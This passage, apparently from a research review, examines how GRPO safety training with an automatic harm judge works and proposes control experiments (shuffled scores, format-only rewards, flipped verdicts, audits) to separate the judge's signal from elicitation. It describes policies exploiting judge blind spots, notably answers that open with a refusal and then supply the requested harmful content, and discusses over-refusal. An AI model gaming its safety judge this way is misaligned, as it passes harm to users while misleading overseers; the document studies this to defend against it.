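The difference probably comes from how GRPO treats small differences in score. Suppose seven answers are plain refusals that Jev rates 0% likely to be harmful, and one is a harmful answer that it rates 5% likely. The yes-or-no reward gives all eight a 1, so every advantage is zero. When the reward uses the probability instead, the harmful answer gets an advantage of −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify meaningless differences between refusals, as described earlier, but here it amplifies a small difference that correctly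 counts against the harmful answer.

The evidence that the yes-or-no reward failed is incomplete. Passed harm rose significantly only on medical and mental-health prompts, by 5.2 and 6.7 points, and these make up a tenth of the harmful prompts. The researchers looked at this split after seeing the results, and they did not confirm the finding with gpt-oss-120b. They also did not run the yes-or-no reward on Qwen.

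With WildGuard, the two reference judges disagreed. Qwen3Guard found almost no remaining harm, while gpt-oss-120b found that passed harm rose in both runs, significantly in one. Most of the answers behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard rated only 18 of the 310 such answers unsafe. Llama's StrongREJECT score, where higher means more harmful, also rose, from 0.018 before training to 0.046 and 0.031. On HarmBench, the same two runs appeared successful, with attack success rates of 4.0% and 6.3%.

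This is the kind of shortcut described as a risk in the third view, because answers that open with a refusal usually have safe content. However, no person checked these answers, and the evidence comes mainly from gpt-oss-120b.

### What people said about the passed answers

Human labels suggest that the blind spot is smaller than the reference judges' verdicts implied. Two annotators labelled 200 answers for Lee and colleagues, taken from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward with a heavier drift penalty. Of 60 answers that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human label, with an interval from 5.0% to 23.3%. By this measure, the reference judges overstated the harm that Jev passed by a factor of seven to nine. Answers that Jev and Qwen3Guard both called safe were almost always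 safe according to the human labels.

The annotators' agreement was low, and where they disagreed, the final label followed one of them. Counting an answer as harmful if either annotator labelled it so raises the share from 13.3% to 33.3%. The two annotators never both labelled a confidently passed answer harmful, so some of Jev's misses may be borderline.

A stronger judge would not have settled which answers were harmful. The audit found ten answers that had been confidently passed but whose final label was harmful. When shown these answers, gpt-4o-mini flagged none. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both much newer and stronger, each flagged only one, and it was the same one. Either the newest models miss the same harms, or they agree with the annotator who called these answers harmless.

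The audit also can't confirm that the yes-or-no reward pushed harm into the blind spot. It covered only the final steps of runs with the probability reward, so it measured how much harm Jev passed at the end but not whether that amount had changed.

### Weak graders and rewards without safety data

The strongest evidence that a judge's accuracy matters little comes from an older OpenAI experiment with PPO. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) split a safety policy into true-or-false statements, such as that an answer contains an apology, refuses, or criticises the user. A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a simple formula combined these probabilities into a score. The training reward was the sum of this score and the output of a reward model trained only on human ratings of helpfulness.

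The researchers then changed the size of the grader while keeping the policy the same. The four graders were right on 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6% of the statements they had labelled by hand. The policy's safety stayed about the same whichever grader they used, but over-refusal fell as the grader grew.

One policy was about as safe as the others even though its grader was right less than half the time. Mu and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't require elicitation. With the smallest graders, the reward mostly encouraged refusing, which lowers the share of harmful answers even if the grader can't recognise harm. If so, the grader's accuracy matters mainly for avoiding unnecessary refusals. This fits the Qwen results above, where low attack success and high over-refusal went together.

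The policy also had help that didn't depend on the grader. The researchers sorted the training prompts by the kind of response they wanted and fine-tuned the policy on ideal answers before reinforcement learning. When they kept the fine-tuning but left out the rule-based score, safety improved moderately over training for helpfulness alone, but less than with the score. When they kept the score but skipped the fine-tuning, the policy did well on safety but refused too often. The score evidently improved safety beyond what the fine-tuning achieved.

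One result in the study does favour elicitation. Reinforcement learning with the helpfulness reward alone made the policy safer than it had been after fine-tuning, even though the helpfulness data included no unsafe requests. The researchers guess that the data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety. Similarly, attack success usually fell in the majority-vote experiment by Khattar and colleagues, which used no safety judge.

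Helpfulness training alone improved safety only to a limited extent. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, 69.3% of the answers from the large policy trained only for helpfulness contained no disallowed content, compared with 96.0% after training with the rule-based score. In tests with human evaluators, the policy trained with the rule-based score avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of its answers and unnecessary refusals in 97.0%. A policy trained on human safety ratings avoided all unsafe content but refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered.

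The direction of the reward matters too. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that GRPO with an opposite reward lowers a model's safety. If training only strengthened whatever a model usually did, reversing the reward would make little difference. The result shows that a reward can steer safety behaviour, but not how much of an ordinary safety gain depends on that steering.

### A scrambled comparison outside safety

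The closest thing to an uninformative control comes from a related task. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse to act on claims that the evidence doesn't support, such as a causal claim with an obvious confounder. The training combined fine-tuning with GRPO, and an automatic judge set the reward. For comparison, Yin trained a second copy the same way but with the claims and answers mismatched.

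The untrained model correctly refused 25% of 40 unsupported claims, the trained model refused all of them, and a copy trained on mismatched data refused 5%. Training on mismatched data also raised the refusal rate for well-supported claims from 8.9% to 91.1%. A safety test made up only of harmful requests would not detect this kind of failure, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

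The automatic judge, which had also set the reward, scored the copy with mismatched data at 56.2%, while language models scored it at 5% in two blind rating sessions. An error that large could make a failed run look successful. The two sessions agreed on all 160 answers to unsupported claims, but neither used human raters, and Yin did not record which models were used.

The experiment provides little evidence about GRPO itself, because fine-tuning alone had already brought the trained model to 100%, leaving no room for GRPO to improve it. Yin also mismatched whole training examples, which gives the model wrong information as well as removing the correct information, whereas random scores within each group of answers would only remove information.

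## Control experiments that separate the judge's signal from elicitation

None of the safety studies discussed so far ran GRPO with scores that carried no information about the answers. Comparing such a run with ordinary judged training would show directly how much of a safety gain needs the judge. The experiment below makes this comparison and adds several other arms, meaning sets of runs that differ in one planned respect. A team that already trains with a safety judge could run most of the arms with small code changes.

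### The arms

All the trained arms start from the same model and use the same prompts, group size, learning rate, drift penalty and number of steps.

| Arm | What sets the reward | What the arm isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Nothing (no training) | The starting point |
| Safety system prompt | Nothing (the model only gets an instruction to decline dangerous requests) | Safe behaviour the model shows when asked for it |
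| Shuffled scores | The judge's scores, dealt out at random within each group | The effect of training without the judge's information |
| Format only | 1 for a well-formed answer, whatever it contains | Gains from tidier answers |
| Judge | The judge's scores | The full effect of the method |
| Judge with extra flips | The judge's scores, with a known share reversed at random | How safety depends on $J$ |
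| Better judge or human labels | A more accurate source of scores | What the judge's errors cost |

The system prompt needs no training, so it is the easiest arm to run after the untrained model. If it lowers attack success as much as training with the judge does, the model was already able to behave safely before training. The judge might still have selected that behaviour during training, so this arm can't replace the shuffled one.

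Some teams already run a baseline without a safety reward. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares GRPO on a mixture of safety and general prompts with GRPO on general prompts alone, for two Qwen3 models. The general-only run gives a fair picture of what ordinary training does to safety. But it removes both the safety prompts and the safety score, so either could explain a difference between the runs. The shuffled arm keeps the harmful prompts and removes only the information in the scores.

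### Shuffling the scores

The training code randomly shuffles the judge's scores within each group before computing the advantages. If the judge passed seven answers and flagged one, the flag goes to one of the eight at random. Every answer's advantage averages zero across shuffles, so on average training pushes a harmful answer down no harder than a safe one.

The permutation must sometimes leave a score where it was. If every answer had to receive another answer's score, harmful answers would score slightly better on average than safe ones. In a group of $G$ answers, the average push toward safe answers would be $-1/(G-1)$ times the judge's. With eight answers, a judge with $J=0.78$ would act like one with $J\approx-0.11$, and the control, which is meant to be neutral, would slowly train the model to be less safe.

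A coin-flip reward also carries no information, but unlike shuffling, it tends to change the size of the advantages. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the advantage of a passed answer under a yes-or-no reward is $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of passed and flagged answers in the group. Shuffling keeps those numbers, so a group with seven passes and one flag has advantages of +0.38 and −2.65 with or without shuffling. A fair coin tends to split a group about evenly, which gives advantages near +1 and −1.

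The number of silent groups changes too. If each of $N$ answers passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both verdicts is

$$m=1-(1-p)^N-p^N$$

and, as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, every other group produces no update. With a fair coin and eight answers, $m$ is 99.2%. In a Llama run by Lee and colleagues, the yes-or-no reward drew updates from about 300 groups of answers to harmful prompts, where a fair coin would have drawn them from about 3,800. The coin-flip arm would then get 12 times as many random updates as the judge arm gets real ones, and a difference in safety could come from that alone.

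Weighting the coin to match the judge's average pass rate doesn't solve this. Suppose the model always refuses nine of every ten harmful prompts and refuses the tenth half the time, so that a perfect judge passes 95% of answers. That judge gives mixed verdicts in only about 10% of groups. A coin that passes 95% of answers gives mixed verdicts in 34% of groups, and most of the extra updates fall on prompts where the judge would have caused none.

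A constant reward has the opposite fault. It gives every completion in a group zero advantage, so the arm reproduces the untrained model. A researcher who used it as the control would credit the judge with the whole gain, including any part that training on an uninformative reward could have produced.

Shuffling the judge's scores within a group leaves some of its signal in place, because the set of scores still determines which prompts cause updates, though not which answers benefit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proves that random rewards carry no information about correctness, but the proof requires each reward to be independent of the prompt, the answer and the training history, so it doesn't cover shuffled scores. A team with spare computing time could also run an arm with coin-flip rewards, which do meet this condition. If the two arms end up equally safe, the information left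 in the shuffled scores probably doesn't matter.

The two arms also become less well matched during training. If the judge arm becomes safer and the shuffled arm doesn't, the judge arm will have more and more silent groups while the shuffled arm keeps updating. One remedy is to record the scores from a judge run and replay them in its shuffled partner, for the same prompts at the same steps but in random order. Both runs then have the same advantages and the same silent groups throughout, and the replayed scores come from answers that the partner did not generate.

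Many safety rewards have several parts, and the researcher must decide which to shuffle. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a score from OpenAI's GPT-4o by a format reward, which is 1 only if the answer has the required structure and makes sense. Shuffling only the GPT-4o scores before multiplying them by each answer's own format reward removes the safety information but still rewards good format. Lee and colleagues scored answers to harmful prompts for harm and answers to other prompts for refusal. Shuffling only the harm scores would show what the harm judge adds while the penalty for refusing harmless requests stays in place.

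### Format, extra noise and better judges

The format-only arm uses a reward like the second half of the one in *DeShortcut-Align*. It matters most when the original training also rewarded format, or when the safety test can misread a badly formed answer. A chat model that already follows the format nearly every time will have almost only silent groups in this arm and barely change. That result is useful if the researcher also reports the share of silent groups, which shows that there was little left to gain from format.

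For the arm with extra flips, the training code reverses each verdict independently with probability $f$. The judge's signal strength becomes

$$J'=(1-2f)\,J$$

Randomly flipping 10%, 25% or 40% of the verdicts of a judge with $J=0.78$ lowers its $J$ to 0.62, 0.39 or 0.16, respectively. Attack success should rise as $J$ falls if the safety gain comes from the judge's information, and stay level if training draws out refusals regardless of the scores.

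A flat curve is harder to interpret than a sloping one because random errors mostly slow training. A long run with $J'=0.39$ may therefore end where the run with $J=0.78$ did, even if the judge's signal caused the entire gain in both. The most informative results come from the runs with the weakest signal and from early checkpoints, before the runs with stronger signals level off.

Flips also change how many groups are silent. To avoid this, the code can shuffle the scores within each group for a random share $q$ of the groups. The average push is then $1-q$ times the judge's, while each group keeps the same set of scores. At $q=0$ this is the judge arm, and at $q=1$ it is the shuffled arm.

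The last arm shows how much the judge's mistakes hurt training. Human labels would be the best source of scores, but Lee and colleagues generated 76,800 answers per run, about 30,700 of them to harmful prompts. Even if people scored only one step in ten, they would have to label about 3,000 answers to harmful prompts in every run. A stronger automatic judge is more practical, but if it brought no improvement, that could mean either that the first judge's errors did little harm or that the stronger judge makes the same ones.

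### What to measure

The researcher should measure attack success and over-refusal with more than one reference judge, none of which set the reward. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which studied defences against multi-turn attacks, re-scored its models on five tests with five judges held out of training. On Qwen3-8B, the version trained on what the study calls a self-verified reward came first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and test, while the version trained on an external judge's reward fell outside the top two in nine. A team using only one held-out judge could easily have missed that difference.

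People also need to check a sample of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models and compared them with the verdicts of four safety judges. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance when the type of attack, the model or the topic changed. The study probably exaggerates the problem, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. For the same reason, it can't show how much harm that judge missed. An audit for these experiments also needs to include answers that the judge passed.

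Some of the human labels will be unclear. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 answers, settled their disagreements by discussion, and still classed 108 as ambiguous or partly harmful. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (77%). The sample deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary answers should be higher.

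Auditing about 100 randomly chosen answers per arm gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true harm rates of 22% and 8%, ignoring variation between runs. The annotators shouldn't know which arm an answer came from. Measuring the judge's error rates takes far more labels. At a harm rate of 8%, a researcher would need about 1,250 random answers to find 100 harmful ones, and a false-pass rate of 12% would still have a margin of error of about six points. Sampling more heavily where judges' verdicts conflict or are uncertain makes this practical, provided the analysis weights each kind of answer by its true frequency.

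Those error rates should be measured on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers caught by a checker without an answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. A judge's score on a fixed public test would not reveal such a change.

The analysis should also split gains by how often the untrained model refused each prompt, because sharpening should help only on prompts it already refused more than half the time. This requires two separate sets of answers from the untrained model, one to sort the prompts and one to measure the starting refusal rate. With only one set, if the model refuses a prompt half the time, a sample of ten answers will contain two or fewer refusals about one time in 18, and the prompt will look like one the model seldom refuses. Later samples will return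 to about half, which will look like a large gain even without training.

Running the control experiments on one model family is not enough. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of choosing which mathematics problems to train on. With the main pool of problems, the method gave a significant gain on two of six models, and a study of either of those two alone would have suggested that it works in general.

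Most of these measurements appear in the reporting protocol that Gupta and Joshi drew up from their survey. They ask researchers to estimate the checker's two error rates, or $J$ and its uncertainty, from the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They also ask for a run with a trusted reward, several seeds or a measure of variance, more than one model family, baselines with random and format-only rewards, and tests written after the model's training data cutoff. They include a breakdown by problem because averages can hide losses. In one study they cite, models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. The protocol doesn't include a shuffled-score run, which would be a stricter version of its random-reward baseline.

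### An invented example

The figures here are invented. The untrained model gives harmful answers to 30% of the test requests. The rate is 22% after training with shuffled scores and 8% after training with the judge.

$$\underbrace{30-8}_{22\ \text{points}}=\underbrace{30-22}_{8\ \text{without the judge's information}}+\underbrace{22-8}_{14\ \text{with it}}$$

By this count, about 36% of the gain would have come from training with uninformative scores and the remaining 64% from the judge's information. These shares depend on the scale. In log-odds, shuffled training moves the model by 0.42 and the judge's information moves it a further 1.18, so the judge's share is 74%. It is safer to report the comparison between 22% and 8%, which is the same on either scale, than a percentage of the gain.

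Over-refusal could change what the 14 points mean. Suppose refusals of harmless requests stayed at 18% with shuffled scores but rose to 45% with the judge. The judge's information would still have caused the lower attack success, but mainly by teaching the model to refuse more often.

### How many runs

Two runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices in training, can end far apart. The two Llama runs by Lee and colleagues with the probability reward, which ended at 4.0% and 15.3% attack success, have a standard deviation of $11.3/\sqrt2\approx8$ points. For a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does, the number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

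$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the difference to detect. With $\sigma=8$, a difference of 14 points needs 5.1 runs, so about 6 per arm, and one of 8 points needs 15.7, so about 16. With samples this small, the usual significance test has slightly less power, and both designs would find their difference about 78% of the time.

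The figure of 16 applies when comparing two trained arms. The 8-point gain in the example is measured against the untrained model, which has no training seed, so about 10 shuffled runs would be enough.

These numbers are very rough because they rely on a standard deviation from only two runs, whose 95% interval starts at 3.6 points and has no useful upper limit. The ten pairs of runs in the same study have standard deviations from 0.3 to 12.5 points, and pooling them gives about 5.5. At 5.5 points, the formula gives 2.4 runs for the larger difference and 7.4 for the smaller, and at 12 points it gives 12 and 35 runs. Runs with uninformative rewards may also vary more than judged ones, since a few of them sometimes produce most of the average gain.

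Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks. In one comparison, two sets of five runs of the same program differed significantly ($p=0.031$). They also show that a small pilot tends to underestimate the variation between runs. With an unlucky pilot of five runs, a researcher might plan for 7 runs per arm when the experiment needs 17. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, more runs than the formula gives, a significance threshold stricter than 5%, and Welch's $t$-test, which doesn't assume that both arms vary equally.

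With six runs per arm and a standard deviation of 8, the 95% interval around the 14-point difference would run from about 4 to 24. Such an experiment could show that the judge's information helped, but not that it supplied most of the gain.

Showing that the judge added nothing is harder still, because a nonsignificant difference may only mean that there were too few runs. Singh and colleagues use equivalence tests, which check whether a difference lies within a margin chosen in advance. If the standard deviation is 8 points and the true difference is zero, it would take about 44 runs per arm to show that the judge changes attack success by less than 5 points in either direction.

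Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Singh and colleagues gave the configurations in each study the same prompts and evaluation samples under each seed, so every seed yielded one difference. If results from paired runs had a correlation of 0.5, about half as many runs would be needed, though nobody has measured this correlation for safety training. They also wrote down their hypotheses, main comparisons and margins before each study. A similar plan here would set judge scores against shuffled scores as the main comparison and fix the step at which to test the model. Most of the cost is computing time, since judge calls cost Lee and colleagues only $1.60 to $2.20 per run with the probability reward.

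### Reading the results

| Shuffled scores against untrained | Judge against shuffled scores | Other evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no change | Clearly safer | Safety improves with $J$, and human labels confirm it | Signal |
| Clearly safer | Equal within the margin | Safety hardly changes with $J$, and gains fall mostly on prompts the model already tended to refuse | Elicitation |
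| Clearly safer | Safer still | Some gain remains when $J'$ is near zero, and the rest grows with $J'$ | Both |
| Any result | Safer according to the training judge, but much less so according to people | The judge's false-pass rate rises between the start and end of training | Exploitation |
| Wide interval | Interval includes both zero and a difference that matters | Too few runs, or model families disagree | Undecided |

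More than one row of the table can apply at once. The judge's signal can improve most answers while the model learns to exploit a blind spot on one topic, so the researcher should also apply the table to each category of harm. Several rows are likely to apply when the test mixes plain harmful requests with jailbreaks, because the untrained model behaves so differently on the two.

The system prompt and format-only arms help explain a gain in the shuffled arm. If a system prompt lowers attack success by a similar amount on the same prompts, training probably increased the frequency of a behaviour the model already had. If the format-only arm matches the shuffled arm, and the shuffled reward kept its format part, better-formed answers are the more likely cause.

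### What can mislead

The subtraction in the example assumes that elicitation works the same way in both arms, but it may not. Consistent scores could prevent the random changes that helped the shuffled model, or build on them. Consistent scores and random changes could also improve the same easy prompts, leaving less for the judge to add. The 14 points are therefore the effect of adding the judge's information to this training procedure, which is the quantity in dispute. Training without that information produces the 8 points, but elicitation need not contribute the same amount in the judge run.

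A two-by-two design can test for some of this interaction. The researcher trains with and without a safety system prompt, each time with real and with shuffled scores. If real scores improve safety by 14 points more than shuffled scores without the system prompt, but by only 3 points more with it, a simple instruction could also supply much of what the judge contributed.

Reporting only the best run can create an apparent gain as large as the judge's. If the results of 16 runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best is on average about 14 points better than the mean. The best of 16 shuffled runs in the invented example would therefore reach about 8% attack success, the same as the average judge run. Choosing the best checkpoint of each run has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues avoided checkpoint selection by using the first evaluation after a fixed budget.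 Safety teams could do the same and also report every run.

Unequal tuning can also make a comparison between arms misleading. Singh and colleagues found that their problem-selection method beat standard GRPO, but doubling standard GRPO's initial learning rate brought it within half a point of the method. A team that tunes the learning rate for the judge arm should put as much effort into tuning it for the shuffled arm. Results can also depend on whether runs are compared after equal numbers of updates or equal numbers of generated tokens. In the same study, a reward for intermediate steps led standard GRPO by 1.5 points after equal updates but trailed it by 14.3 points after equal tokens. Because silent groups make the number of useful updates differ between the safety arms, researchers should report the number of useful updates along with the number of steps.

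Several reference judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each. With an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of $k$ judges, the number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

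The correlation among the nine judges was 0.39, so together they gave about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models gave the equivalent of 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family or the wording of the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

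Errors that the reference judge shares with the training judge are most dangerous when they affect the arms differently. If the reference judge makes the same random errors in both arms, they only shrink the measured difference, so a true gap of 14 points would appear as about 11 if the reference judge's $J$ were 0.8. But if a policy learns to give harmful answers that both judges miss, it will look safer than the shuffled model. The flip experiment might not reveal this, because weakening the training judge's scores also weakens the reward for exploiting it. The audit has to include answers from both arms that every automatic judge passed.
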